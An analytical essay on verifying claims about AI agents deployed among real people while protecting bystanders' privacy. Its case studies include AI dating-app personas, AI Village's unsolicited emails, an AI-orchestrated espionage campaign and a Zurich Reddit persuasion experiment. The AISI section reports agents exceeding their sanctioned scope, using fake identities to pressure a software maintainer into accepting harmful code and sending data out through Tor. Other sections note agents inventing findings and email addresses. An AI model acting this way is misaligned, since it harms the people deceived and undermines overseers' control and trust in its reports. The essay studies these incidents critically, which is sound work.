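# Verifying claims about AI agents in the real world without exposing bystanders

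## What has to be proved, and whose privacy is at stake?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as sending emails, filling in forms and chatting with whoever answers. AI companies and research groups now publish figures on what such agents have done, for instance how many people they persuaded, hired or deceived. These figures are deployment claims, which are public statements about what an AI system did in use among real people or organisations. Outsiders have good reason to want proof of these claims, but the proof consists mostly of other people's conversations.

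DateBench, a test of AI models on a dating app, reports that the models obtained phone numbers from 355 strangers. Someone with the list could check this by calling some of the numbers. If the person who answers remembers giving the number to a match, that entry is probably genuine. But the call may well intrude more than the original chat did, because the DateBench team has to share the number with the caller, who then has to explain how he got it. The person may learn only then, perhaps with a spouse in the room, that the match was a machine and that a third party knows about it.

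A handful of calls would not prove much either, and greater certainty would mean disturbing more people. Suppose a checker draws 20 of the 355 numbers at random and all 20 people confirm. The checker can then be 95% confident that no more than 48 of the entries, about one in seven, are invented. To lower that limit to below one in a hundred, the checker would have to call 187 people, over half the list, and rely on all of them to answer and tell the truth.

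*Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI impersonation, uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's principle of contextual integrity to explain what is wrong with the call. People share information under the norms of one setting, and their consent does not extend to other settings, so someone who gives a number to a match has not consented to an auditor having it.

### The people in the record

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a China-based app studio that used the company's model, Claude, to run more than 4,700 invented personas on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas chatted with at least 25,000 people. In this case, Anthropic is the lab, which made the model and published the claim. The studio is the user, the party that directed the agents. The 25,000 people are bystanders, meaning people whom an AI agent deals with or records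 and who agreed neither to use it nor to be studied. They count as bystanders even though they signed up for the apps, because the studio advertised the apps as fully human.

Consenting participants have protections that nobody in the dating-app case had, even when researchers withhold something from them. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers recruited volunteers to chat with two partners for a week. They told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, but not that one partner was a language model. An ethics board approved the deception. The volunteers agreed in advance to anonymised logging, and afterwards the researchers told them the truth and offered to delete their data.

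One project can involve both participants and bystanders. In the *Who are you?* study, the participants were 20 friends of the lead author, who agreed to play a game in which they tried to tell him from an AI impersonator. The impersonator drew on ten years of his private messages with 2,949 people, including friends, colleagues and former partners. Those people were bystanders because they were in the system's records but never interacted with it. Makers of household gadgets ran into the same problem with visitors and neighbours. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined the privacy policies of 20 brands to see whether each company acknowledged that its product may capture people who do not use it.

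Terms of service don't settle the question of bystanders' privacy, because they bind the people who accept them, and a stranger who gets a message from somebody's agent has not accepted them. In OpenAI's *Business terms*, the customer promises to have "all rights, licenses, and permissions" needed for its input. Anthropic asks users to make sure they have the authority before they instruct Claude to act on another company's service, in a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, part of a database of such terms. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* does not apply to personal data that a business customer enters; the customer is the controller, the party responsible for how the data is used.

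These clauses all divide responsibility between the lab and the user. If a user falsely promises that someone else has given permission, the lab has a complaint against the user, but that other person still hasn't agreed to anything. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages, and critics raised this same problem, noting that the other party to each conversation gets no notice and cannot opt out. Data-protection law and research ethics may still protect that person, regardless of what the user agreed to.

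The most obvious harm to a bystander is being publicly identified by name. A phone number, a profile photo or an unusual job title in a published transcript (the full text of an agent's exchanges and actions) is enough to identify them. Another harm is having a sensitive fact about them released. In the small number of dating-app conversations that Anthropic sampled closely, some people had told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. For a married person, even having been on the app is sensitive.

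People can also be recognised without being named if they belong to a small group. The impersonation study refers to its 20 friends by codes, but it also gives their age range, 24 to 41, and says that all were men, all knew the lead author, and exactly one was a master's student. One remark, printed under its speaker's code, recalls a bachelor party in a particular city. A stranger couldn't identify the speaker from that, but anyone who was at the party probably could, and could then read whatever else appears under the same code. These men had agreed to take part, whereas bystanders face the same risk without having been asked, and the people most able to recognise them are the ones whose opinions matter most to them.

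The researchers were much stricter with the 2,949. They replaced the senders' names with codes, deleted the key, and destroyed the processed messages when the study ended. Google has since retired the model they used, and they say the deployment "cannot be re-run by anyone, including ourselves". Destroying the messages was probably right for the people in them, but it also means that no one can check the evidence.

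One way to avoid the conflict is to test agents in a simulation, where there are no bystanders. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) measured the cost of running a romance scam with AI agents in a synthetic online environment, and found that mid-sized open-source models cut it by more than 90% compared with human labour. Logs from such a test can be published without exposing any real victim. But they can only prove claims about the simulation, while deployment claims are about how real people would respond.

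### The four parts of a claim

Authenticity means that the reported events happened and involved real people. A claim can fail this test because somebody made up the entries, but a lab can also make a false claim in good faith. On the apps in Anthropic's case, about three in four profiles were Claude personas, and the studio had instructed them never to disclose that they were automated. An agent that collects phone numbers on such an app may be chatting with other bots, and the group running it could honestly report those bots as human strangers.

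Completeness means that nobody left out relevant records or runs. A group that tried its agents on ten accounts and reported only the best two would mislead readers even if every published conversation were real. Similarly, the significance of the 355 phone numbers depends on whether 500 people chatted with the agents or 50,000 did. Completeness is the hardest part to check because a missing record leaves no trace in the ones that remain.

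The romance-scam study shows what disclosure buys. Of 32 volunteers who enrolled in the main experiment, 10 withdrew, so the results rest on 22. The researchers reported this and put the withdrawals down to lack of time or interest. A sceptical reader can still wonder whether the ten who lost interest were the ones who found their chat partners least convincing. With 22 tidy logs and no mention of the others, it would not have occurred to anyone to ask. (The volunteers' right to delete their data complicates things further, because a gap in the records can have a perfectly honourable cause.)

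Attribution means that the named model did what the lab credits to it, without undisclosed human help. On the dating apps, the studio also hired gig workers to take the live video calls that Claude could not. The workers also sent messages, usually by tapping one of three replies suggested by a smaller, non-Anthropic model. A reader of those chats would struggle to tell which lines Claude wrote and which a worker had sent from the other model's suggestions.

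Even the name of the model can be wrong. Anthropic reported that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. A researcher who tested Kimi during that time might have been testing Claude instead. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and took the evidence from its own logs, so outsiders would want to check this claim too.

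It also has to be proved that the numbers follow from the records, since a headline can be wrong even when every record is genuine. In the impersonation study, players had to pick the real man from two candidates, an AI and a human friend, who were both posing as him. They picked the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. A press office could report this as "AI beats friends 70% of the time". The researchers declined to, because ten fair coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time (p = 0.34), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 89%.

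Simple counts can also be hard to verify. Anthropic's figure of at least 25,000 "unique individuals" depends on how its analysts distinguished one person with two accounts from two people. To redo that count properly, an outsider would want the identifiers that must be withheld to protect privacy.

A phone call to one of the 355 tests authenticity but does little to test the other claims, because the person who answers cannot know how many others refused or whether a human typed the messages.

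### Who has to be convinced

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, uses the standard terms for the two sides of a check. A prover wants to show that something is true while keeping its data private, and a verifier wants to be sure that it is. In Harack's examples, the verifier might be a customer who wants to know which model is answering, an auditor who wants deeper access than an ordinary user gets, or a state that wants to know that a rival is keeping to a treaty.

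Deployment claims have at least six kinds of verifier. Members of the public see only what the lab publishes. Journalists can phone people and publish their conclusions while withholding the names. Researchers want data they can reanalyse themselves. Hired assessors may see a great deal, but they work under contract to the lab they are assessing. Regulators can sometimes compel a lab to hand over records, which the regulators then keep largely confidential. Courts can also compel disclosure, and they let the opposing party challenge the evidence, but only as far as the dispute requires.

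Proof that satisfies one of these verifiers often doesn't help the next, because it rests on what the first one saw. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the publisher identities behind the dating apps and details of how the studio had evaded their store reviews. It also published domain names, a network address and a list of app brands, which let outsiders confirm that the apps existed. A newspaper reader can't use any of that to confirm the 25,000 people or the three-to-one ratio of bots to humans. In its report on the case, *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 cautioned that the findings came from Anthropic alone and that no independent third party had verified them. It also noted that Anthropic had not named the studio or disclosed how much money users had lost.

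Showing the full records to every verifier in turn would fix this, but each new verifier would be one more person who knows about the bystanders. Harack points out that human inspectors can later recall what they have seen, whereas programmers can write code that keeps only what the check requires.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes the case for public evidence on a related problem, the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. She thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should produce concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then learn enough about each other's methods to try them. Scientists elsewhere, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from rapid AI development,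 could join the debate. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator had investigated thoroughly or gone easy on the company, which they can't do if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

Her point about evaluators applies almost unchanged to deployment claims. "An independent firm has confirmed the 355" is weak evidence if the firm phoned three people and much stronger evidence if it phoned 187. The firm can publish how many calls it made, how it chose whom to call and how many people failed to confirm, without exposing anyone.

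Cotra accepts that readers must still trust evaluators not to lie outright, and she accepts redactions that protect a company's intellectual property. When METR reported on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra's argument is harder to apply when the withheld information belongs to a bystander. A company that withholds its own code can later decide to release it, or a regulator can press it to do so, but a lab cannot waive the privacy of 355 strangers on their behalf, however useful the evidence would be.

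## What could outsiders check when agents dealt with people who had not agreed?

The DateBench team published little beyond its results in November 2026. Five AI models ran 15 profiles on a dating app for six days and held 1,277 conversations. Besides the 355 phone numbers, the team counted 510 agreements to meet, using another model to judge which conversations contained one. It withheld the prompts, the code, the name of the app and the names of its members. It also didn't measure how many numbers a person would have collected with the same profiles.

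### Totals without records

Readers can do a limited check of the reported figures with simple arithmetic. The models obtained a phone number in 27.8% of conversations and an agreement to meet in 39.9%. There were 155 more agreements than phone numbers, so some people must have agreed to meet without giving a number, which is plausible because they could arrange the date on the app. Each profile averaged about 14 conversations a day, which would be a lot for a person with a job but is easy for a program. Readers can also check whether the results for the five models add up to the totals.

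All of these checks would pass if the team had made the numbers up. A forger could write down five plausible rows, one for each model, and total them in a spreadsheet, so the table would add up. A more careful forger could simulate 1,277 conversations, giving each a 28% chance of yielding a phone number. The total would usually land within 20 or so of 355, and the differences between models would look as irregular as those in real data. Adding up the table therefore catches only typing errors and careless fabrication. There is no particular reason to think that the DateBench team invented its numbers.

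Even an honestly reported count could mislead. People on dating apps sometimes give a false phone number to get rid of someone, so 355 numbers do not necessarily belong to 355 people, even if none of the matches was a bot.

The count of 510 agreements is less certain, because it depends on how well the judging model interprets a chat, including whether a reply like "maybe next week" counts as an agreement. Suppose the model caught every real agreement but also wrongly found an agreement in 10% of the other conversations. It would then report 510 agreements when the true number was 425. The team could measure this error by having people read a couple of hundred conversations and comparing their verdicts with the model's. It could publish the error rate without publishing any of the chats.

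It is just as hard to check how much of the success was due to the models. Without the prompts and code, outsiders can't tell whether a person chose the matches, wrote the opening lines or stepped in when a chat was going badly. They also can't tell how much the photos contributed. If the team divided the 15 profiles evenly, each model had three, and one very attractive profile could have put a mediocre model at the top of the table. Without a human baseline, a rate of 27.8% might be remarkable or might be what any polite person would get with those photos.

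The best argument for DateBench's secrecy is that it exposed none of the matches to the public. But most of what the team withheld, including its prompts, its code and the researchers' names, need not reveal anything about the matches. The researchers' anonymity makes things worse for the matches, because the team has their phone numbers and presumably their messages, and anyone who suspects they were among the 1,277 does not know whom to ask to delete the data.

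### An open log

Sage, a non-profit, did nearly the reverse with its AI Village. In April 2025 it gave four AI agents a computer each, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. It published recordings of their work on a public replay site. It later added six more models and occasionally changed the goal. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that the agents had raised $1,984 by late September. On Christmas Day 2025 their goal was to do random acts of kindness.

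One of these acts was an email to Rob Pike, a software engineer who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the internet. The email thanked him at length for his work and was signed "Claude Opus 4.5". Pike posted it on the social network Bluesky with a furious reply.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* how he investigated what had happened. He couldn't easily find the incident by clicking through the replay site, but his browser's developer tools showed that the page was loading large files of structured data that looked like full transcripts of the agents' actions. He used a command-line tool he had written to open the page for that day and save everything it loaded. He then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write a script to split the saved archive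 into separate files, which he searched for Pike's name. Finally, he asked Claude Code to pick out the relevant entries and put them in order.

The resulting timeline covers six minutes. At 18:37 UTC the agent noted that it had found Pike's email address in the data attached to a code change on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. It typed the address into Gmail, but its session ended before it could write anything else. Two minutes later it had added a subject line, and by 18:42 it had typed six paragraphs of thanks. At 18:43 it recorded that it had pressed the send button and that its "Sent" folder had gone from 58 messages to 59.

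The evidence that the agent's log is authentic is strong, mainly because Pike had his own copy of the email. The log gives the time of sending as 10:43 a.m. on the US west coast (18:43 UTC). Pike's screenshot shows 5:43, which is the same moment in Sydney. The subject and contents also match. To fake the log, Sage would have had to invent one that matched an email already in a stranger's inbox and that made Sage look bad.

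The log also helps outsiders trace how the email came about. Sage's people had set a vague goal, and the entries show the agent looking up Pike's address and composing the message over several sessions. Nobody told it to write to him. Readers who saw only the email often got this wrong. Willison came across people who were outraged at Anthropic for emailing strangers, though Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. Outsiders can't confirm from the log that the model labelled Claude Opus 4.5 really was that model, so they have to take Sage's word for it.

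Many of the entries are the agent's own account of what it did, and such accounts contain mistakes. The agent headed its list of good deeds "Day 268", while the replay site filed the same events under day 265. That discrepancy hardly matters, but a larger one might. In November 2025 Sage wrote about a two-week period in which its Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. We know from Sage's own investigation that most of the emails contained errors or inventions and that the agents had made up most of the addresses, so counting 300 emails as 300 people contacted would have been badly wrong.

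Even with this record, outsiders cannot confirm that nothing is missing. The rising count in the "Sent" folder helps a little. If one entry ended at 59 and the next began at 62, a reader would know to look for three missing emails. But Sage controls both the mailbox and the website, so it could have left out an entire session or changed an entry before Willison saved his copy, and the copy would not show it.

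This evidence exposed the people the agents had emailed. Pike had published the email he received himself, but the log made the other recipients' emails public. It named two other well-known programmers, gave the minute at which the agent had written to each, and listed people the agent was considering for the next message. A screenshot showed another agent thanking the staff of an educational charity. Willison had to black out the email addresses in his post because the underlying data gave them in full. The email to Pike warned him that conversations with the system were public by default and that he should not share anything private, but his name and email address were already in the log by the time he could read it.

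Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, replied to Willison that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, and that Sage had now instructed them not to send unsolicited emails. He conceded that Sage probably should have done so earlier, when the agents began writing to organisations, but he thought the agents had wasted very little of anyone's time. He said Sage had given them email accounts to see how well they handled real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. In a remark Hawking quotes, he called it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

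Willison had objected to the agents contacting strangers without a person reviewing the message first, and the new instruction partly addressed this. He initially thought that Sage should simply disable the accounts, but then realised that an agent with free use of a web browser could sign up for another, so an instruction was needed either way. Neither his objection nor the instruction concerned the published record. If the agents stop emailing strangers, they will create no new bystanders of this kind, but the bystanders from Christmas Day are still in the files that Willison downloaded.

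### A report without technical evidence

In November 2025, a month before the Pike email, Anthropic described what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, and security researchers complained that it had published too little. The company concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, but said it had notified them and worked with the authorities.

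The critics wanted indicators of compromise, the traces an attacker leaves, such as network addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Security teams routinely exchange them so that others can search their own systems. Anthropic's report had none. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, thought the omission suggested that Anthropic did not want outsiders to see how ordinary the attack had been. Anthropic itself said the attackers had relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, told the news site Ars Technica that he found it hard to believe the attackers were getting such obedient and competent work out of models that frustrate everyone else.

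Anthropic made one correction soon after publication. It had written that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, and it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The two rates may differ by a factor of a thousand, but readers could not have told from the evidence in the report which was right. Anthropic had already partly answered Tentler's point in the report, writing that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, much as other users do.

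That admission makes Anthropic's account more believable, since a company advertising its model's abilities had little reason to include it. It also means the logs aren't reliable evidence on their own. If Claude wrote that it had broken into a database, an investigator would still need to ask the database's owner whether the break-in happened.

Indicators would have helped a good deal to answer the critics' doubts about authenticity. Any company could have searched its records for the attackers' addresses, and one that found them would have had its own evidence, which it could have kept private or published. Indicators mostly describe the attacker's equipment, so publishing them need not identify the victims, although some can (a fake login page often has the target's name in its address). Anthropic's later report on the dating apps included indicators without naming any bystanders.

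They would have helped much less in establishing whether a person or a model chose each step, which was the newsworthy part. A victim's records show only that somebody broke in. Only Anthropic's logs could show who chose the steps, and even with the logs a reader would need to know what the 80 to 90% is a percentage of. If it is a share of commands typed, a person who made six decisions would account for almost none of the total but may still have run the whole operation. Anthropic could have explained how it counted without exposing anyone.

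Claude had collected passwords and sorted through stolen data, so publishing its full transcripts would have leaked some of that data again. The people it belonged to, presumably employees and customers of the victim organisations, would have been bystanders to both the theft and the publication. They were also less likely than the organisations to have heard about the theft from Anthropic.

### Coded names and a public website

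In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in its own tests had targeted real people. The agents were supposed to break into a simulated computer network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake online identities to pressure a maintainer, a volunteer who helps run the project, to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

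Readers can build a table by model from the figures AISI gave. Anthropic supplied one of those figures, the nine runs in the top row, and readers can calculate the row for the other five models by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
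| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The rows add up, but that doesn't prove AISI was honest, just as it wouldn't for DateBench. Unlike with DateBench, however, several others could have contradicted the account. GitHub, where much of the activity took place, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules and worked with AISI to remove what they had left behind. According to Carrier Management (2026), GitHub also confirmed that it had suspended the fake accounts. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine transcripts from its model, Mythos 5, one of them in depth. Anthropic had good reason to object if AISI had blamed the model for something it had not done. AISI was also reporting its own failure, which people seldom invent.

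Attribution was better supported here than in the other cases because AISI had run the models itself and listed how its staff had contributed. In a number of runs, staff had given the agent the wrong instructions, which made the task appear impossible within the intended limits. AISI added that agents had sometimes behaved this way even with the right instructions, and that nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

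People still disagree about how much of the blame should go to the model. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She worried that talk of AI "going rogue" would hide the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety group Apollo Research, put more weight on the fact that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken unauthorised routes. Neither disputed what the agents had done. AISI found mixed evidence about when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and could not say when this happened. More access to the records might not settle that question, because the people with full access had not settled it.

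Outsiders again had to trust that AISI's account was complete. AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading and found nothing amiss in 112, but outsiders have not seen those 112. Earlier tests may also have had problems that went unnoticed, because AISI discovered this one only when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that behaved just as badly without using Tor might have escaped notice. AISI said it was going back over past evaluations and working out the scope of an independent review with METR.

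The counts also cannot be treated as a rate. Nine out of 43 runs is 21%, but the runs were not independent, because one agent had left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI warned that it could not say how likely such behaviour was under other conditions.

AISI was careful with the people involved. In August it contacted the affected parties and worked with GitHub to notify the users whom the agents had approached, so these bystanders, unlike DateBench's, learned what had happened to them. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, stressed that the affected people had no part in the evaluation (AISI, 2026). AISI did not name them publicly, and The Record noted at the time that AISI had not identified the software project either. In extracts from the technical report reproduced by Willison (2026), codes replace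 the names of both the people and the agents' accounts, and someone who had publicly warned about the harmful code appears as "PERSON_C". When reporters asked for more, AISI declined interviews with Scientific American and referred Reuters to its report.

The codes that AISI's report used in place of names protected identities for about two weeks. On 20 August, Reuters published an interview with PERSON_C, a university student, under his real name. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) summarised the interview, stated which code in AISI's report was his, and printed the name of the project and the maintainer's username. The argument over the software code had taken place on a public website, so anyone who had seen it, including the participants, could recognise it from AISI's description.

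The student's account to Reuters helped with verification. He had been on the receiving end of the exchange and did not work for AISI or Anthropic, and his account agreed with theirs. He also said that he had not realised he was arguing with a machine and had begun to doubt his own judgement, which the agents' transcripts could not show. He chose to talk to Reuters, and the story reflected well on him.

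But his decision also affected other people's privacy. Once readers know who PERSON_C is, they can connect everything AISI wrote under that code to him and work out who else was in the conversation. The maintainer's username has now appeared in the press beside the project's name, and SC Media did not quote any interview with the maintainer.

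## What do law and research ethics require when people were never asked?

Nobody asked the student who argued with AISI's agents whether he wanted to be in the test, although he could choose whether to speak to Reuters. A university researcher would normally have to ask first, or convince an ethics board that the study could not work if participants were asked. Companies often face no such requirement. In Europe, data-protection law gives bystanders some rights regardless of who runs the experiment.

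### When researchers may skip consent

The main American rules for research on people are in the Common Rule, a regulation that about twenty federal departments and agencies have adopted. It covers people whom researchers study by interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. Someone chatting with a research team's AI agent is almost certainly covered, even if the team never learns who that person is.

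An ethics board can waive consent under the Common Rule if a study meets five conditions. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. The researchers must be unable to practicably carry out the study without the waiver. If they use identifiable private information, they must show that they could not practicably use de-identified information instead. The waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare. The researchers must also tell people about the study afterwards whenever that is appropriate.

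A study like DateBench would have trouble meeting these conditions. A board might accept the risk of being led on or stood up by a match as minimal, because people on dating apps ordinarily face it. But they don't ordinarily face the risk of confiding in a match and later learning that a research team has the messages. The team would also have to explain why it could not recruit volunteers and warn them that some of their matches would be machines. That would be slower and more expensive, but a board shouldn't consider it impracticable for those reasons alone.

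The rules on deception are looser when people have agreed to take part. The Common Rule exempts brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults from most of its requirements, and allows researchers to mislead participants who have agreed in advance to be misled. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study is valuable enough and no honest method would work. Psychologists must then debrief participants, which means explaining the deception, as early as they can and no later than the end of data collection. They must also let participants withdraw their data.

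Researchers who only read public posts usually fall outside the Common Rule, because the posts are not private information. The people who wrote them may still object. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and her colleagues said they had ethical approval but retracted their paper because it had distressed the community they studied.

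The Common Rule applies only to research that the federal government carries out or funds, which is the biggest gap. Many universities follow it for all their research, but a company that pays for its own experiments generally does not have to. Maryland is an exception because its law extends the federal rules to all research on people in the state. A company can also call its work a product test, which may not meet the rule's definition of research as a systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge.

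Facebook benefited from this gap in 2014, when it published a study in which it had secretly altered users' news feeds to see whether their moods changed. The journal *PNAS* printed an expression of concern about the lack of consent, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. An AI company that sends agents to strangers at its own expense is in much the same position today.

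### The Reddit experiment

In November 2024, researchers linked to the University of Zurich began a secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards its writer a "delta". For four months, the researchers used accounts that posted AI-written replies to compete for deltas. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unsigned draft, describes the results.

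The researchers' software assigned each new post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas. For every post, the system drafted 16 replies and chose one through a knockout tournament judged by a model. An account posted the winner after a delay of ten minutes to three hours.

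The personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community-aligned ones 9%. Human commenters managed about 3%. The researchers calculated that the personalised replies did better than 99% of the forum's regular users.

The replies often came from invented people. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting to make sure it was harmless. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes their profiling prompt, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and told the model not to worry about privacy.

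That profiling, which involved guessing strangers' ethnicity and politics, was the most intrusive part of the experiment, and the draft gives no good evidence that it helped to persuade them. The 95% confidence intervals largely overlap, running from 13% to 25% for the personalised replies and from 12% to 23% for the generic ones.

The overall effect is harder to dismiss. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded every post that later disappeared, which left 478. If unconvinced posters were more likely to delete their posts, this would have inflated the success rate. But if the 478 posts were divided evenly among the conditions, about 70 produced a delta. Even if none of the discarded posts did, the rate would be 70 in 1,061, or about 6.6%, still more than double the human figure.

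It is less clear what caused the effect. A reply can persuade because it is well argued or because its writer claims personal experience of the topic, and most human commenters presumably don't invent a life story for each argument. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program* also criticises the study for having no controls for bots and trolls. Some of the posters who awarded deltas may have been bots.

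### Who approved it, and who objected

The university's account is quite different from the draft's statement that its ethics committee approved the study. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that a researcher submitted the project in April 2024 as one of four studies, and the only one with AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers followed neither of the last two recommendations, and the committee could not compel them to, because its opinions are not legally binding.

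The researchers also changed the experiment after the review. They had told the committee that the AI would argue from people's values, but they switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. By then the lead researcher had left the university. The university said that none of its staff or students had taken part in the experiment while it was running, but it gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

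The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, after finishing it. They apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI but argued that the subject's importance justified doing so. The moderators said they would have refused permission. They complained to the university and asked it to apologise, tighten its oversight and advise against publication. The university replied that it could not legally prevent publication, and that suppressing the paper would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

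On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people on the forum might stop debating in good faith if they suspect the other side is a bot. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands. Within days, the researchers had decided not to publish.

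The researchers' best defence was that they could not have answered the question without deceiving people. Participants in earlier studies were paid and knew they were being observed, so they may have behaved differently. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without approaching anyone. That method avoids experimenting on the posters, but it can't show whether a real poster would have awarded the delta.

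Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, accepts that researchers sometimes have to do without consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she gives conditions close to those of the Common Rule: low risk, no other scientific method, enough knowledge to be gained, and a debriefing that lets people remove their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school's head before studying the school. She thinks that pretending to be a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, but admits she might not have foreseen this had she reviewed it.

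### What withholding the paper achieved

The decision not to publish did little for the people in the experiment. They had already had the conversations, and withholding the paper did not delete the researchers' profiles of them or reveal to them what the model had guessed. If the paper had reported totals, as the draft did, it would not have exposed anyone else. The draft remained available because Retraction Watch had saved a copy before the researchers closed public access to theirs.

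The moderators' better reason for opposing publication was deterrence. They argued that researchers who break a community's rules should not be able to publish the results, because others would then do the same. Deterrence protects people in future experiments rather than those in the past one. It may work on academics, who need publications, but it is unlikely to stop a company that wants the results for its own use.

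Outsiders lost most of their chance to check the result, but Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI-written comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the archive with the help of another AI model and found that 43% of the comments contained a first-person claim to some identity, such as a profession or an experience. The draft does not mention the invented identities, so outsiders learned something important from the archive that the researchers had left out.

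However, the archive does not show which model wrote each comment or which condition it belonged to, so nobody can use it to recalculate the 18%, 17% and 9%. Even the size of the experiment is uncertain. The draft refers to 1,061 posts, the archive contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, and The Decoder gives a total of 1,783 comments. The differences may be innocent, since the draft describes the experiment as ongoing and the archive includes comments on other forums, but only the researchers could confirm this.

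The researchers could have made the result much easier to check by labelling each archived comment with its model and condition, and listing which posts they had discarded. The labels would have revealed which posters the researchers had profiled, but not what they had concluded about them. That would have been a real harm, but a small one compared with what had already happened to the posters.

### What European law adds

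The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as universities. It applies to organisations established in the EU, and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An American lab could therefore fall under it if its agents profile people in Berlin, but might not if it only receives an occasional email from there.

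Anyone who decides why and how to use personal data needs a legal basis. Consent is one, but a lab without it would usually claim a legitimate interest, and would then have to show that it needs the data and that the person's interests do not outweigh its own. Data about health, ethnicity, political opinions or sex life need a further justification, such as explicit consent or a research provision in EU or national law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection extends to information that reveals such facts indirectly. It would probably cover guesses about a Reddit user's ethnicity and politics. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the profiling concerned her, although her office had not opened a formal investigation.

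The GDPR also requires notice. When an organisation collects data directly from a person, as when someone types a message to its agent, Article 13 requires it to explain at that moment who it is and why it wants the data. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as a posting history. The organisation must then give notice within a month, and no later than its first message if it uses the data to contact the person. Under a literal reading, the Reddit accounts' first reply to each person would have had to say that it was part of an experiment.

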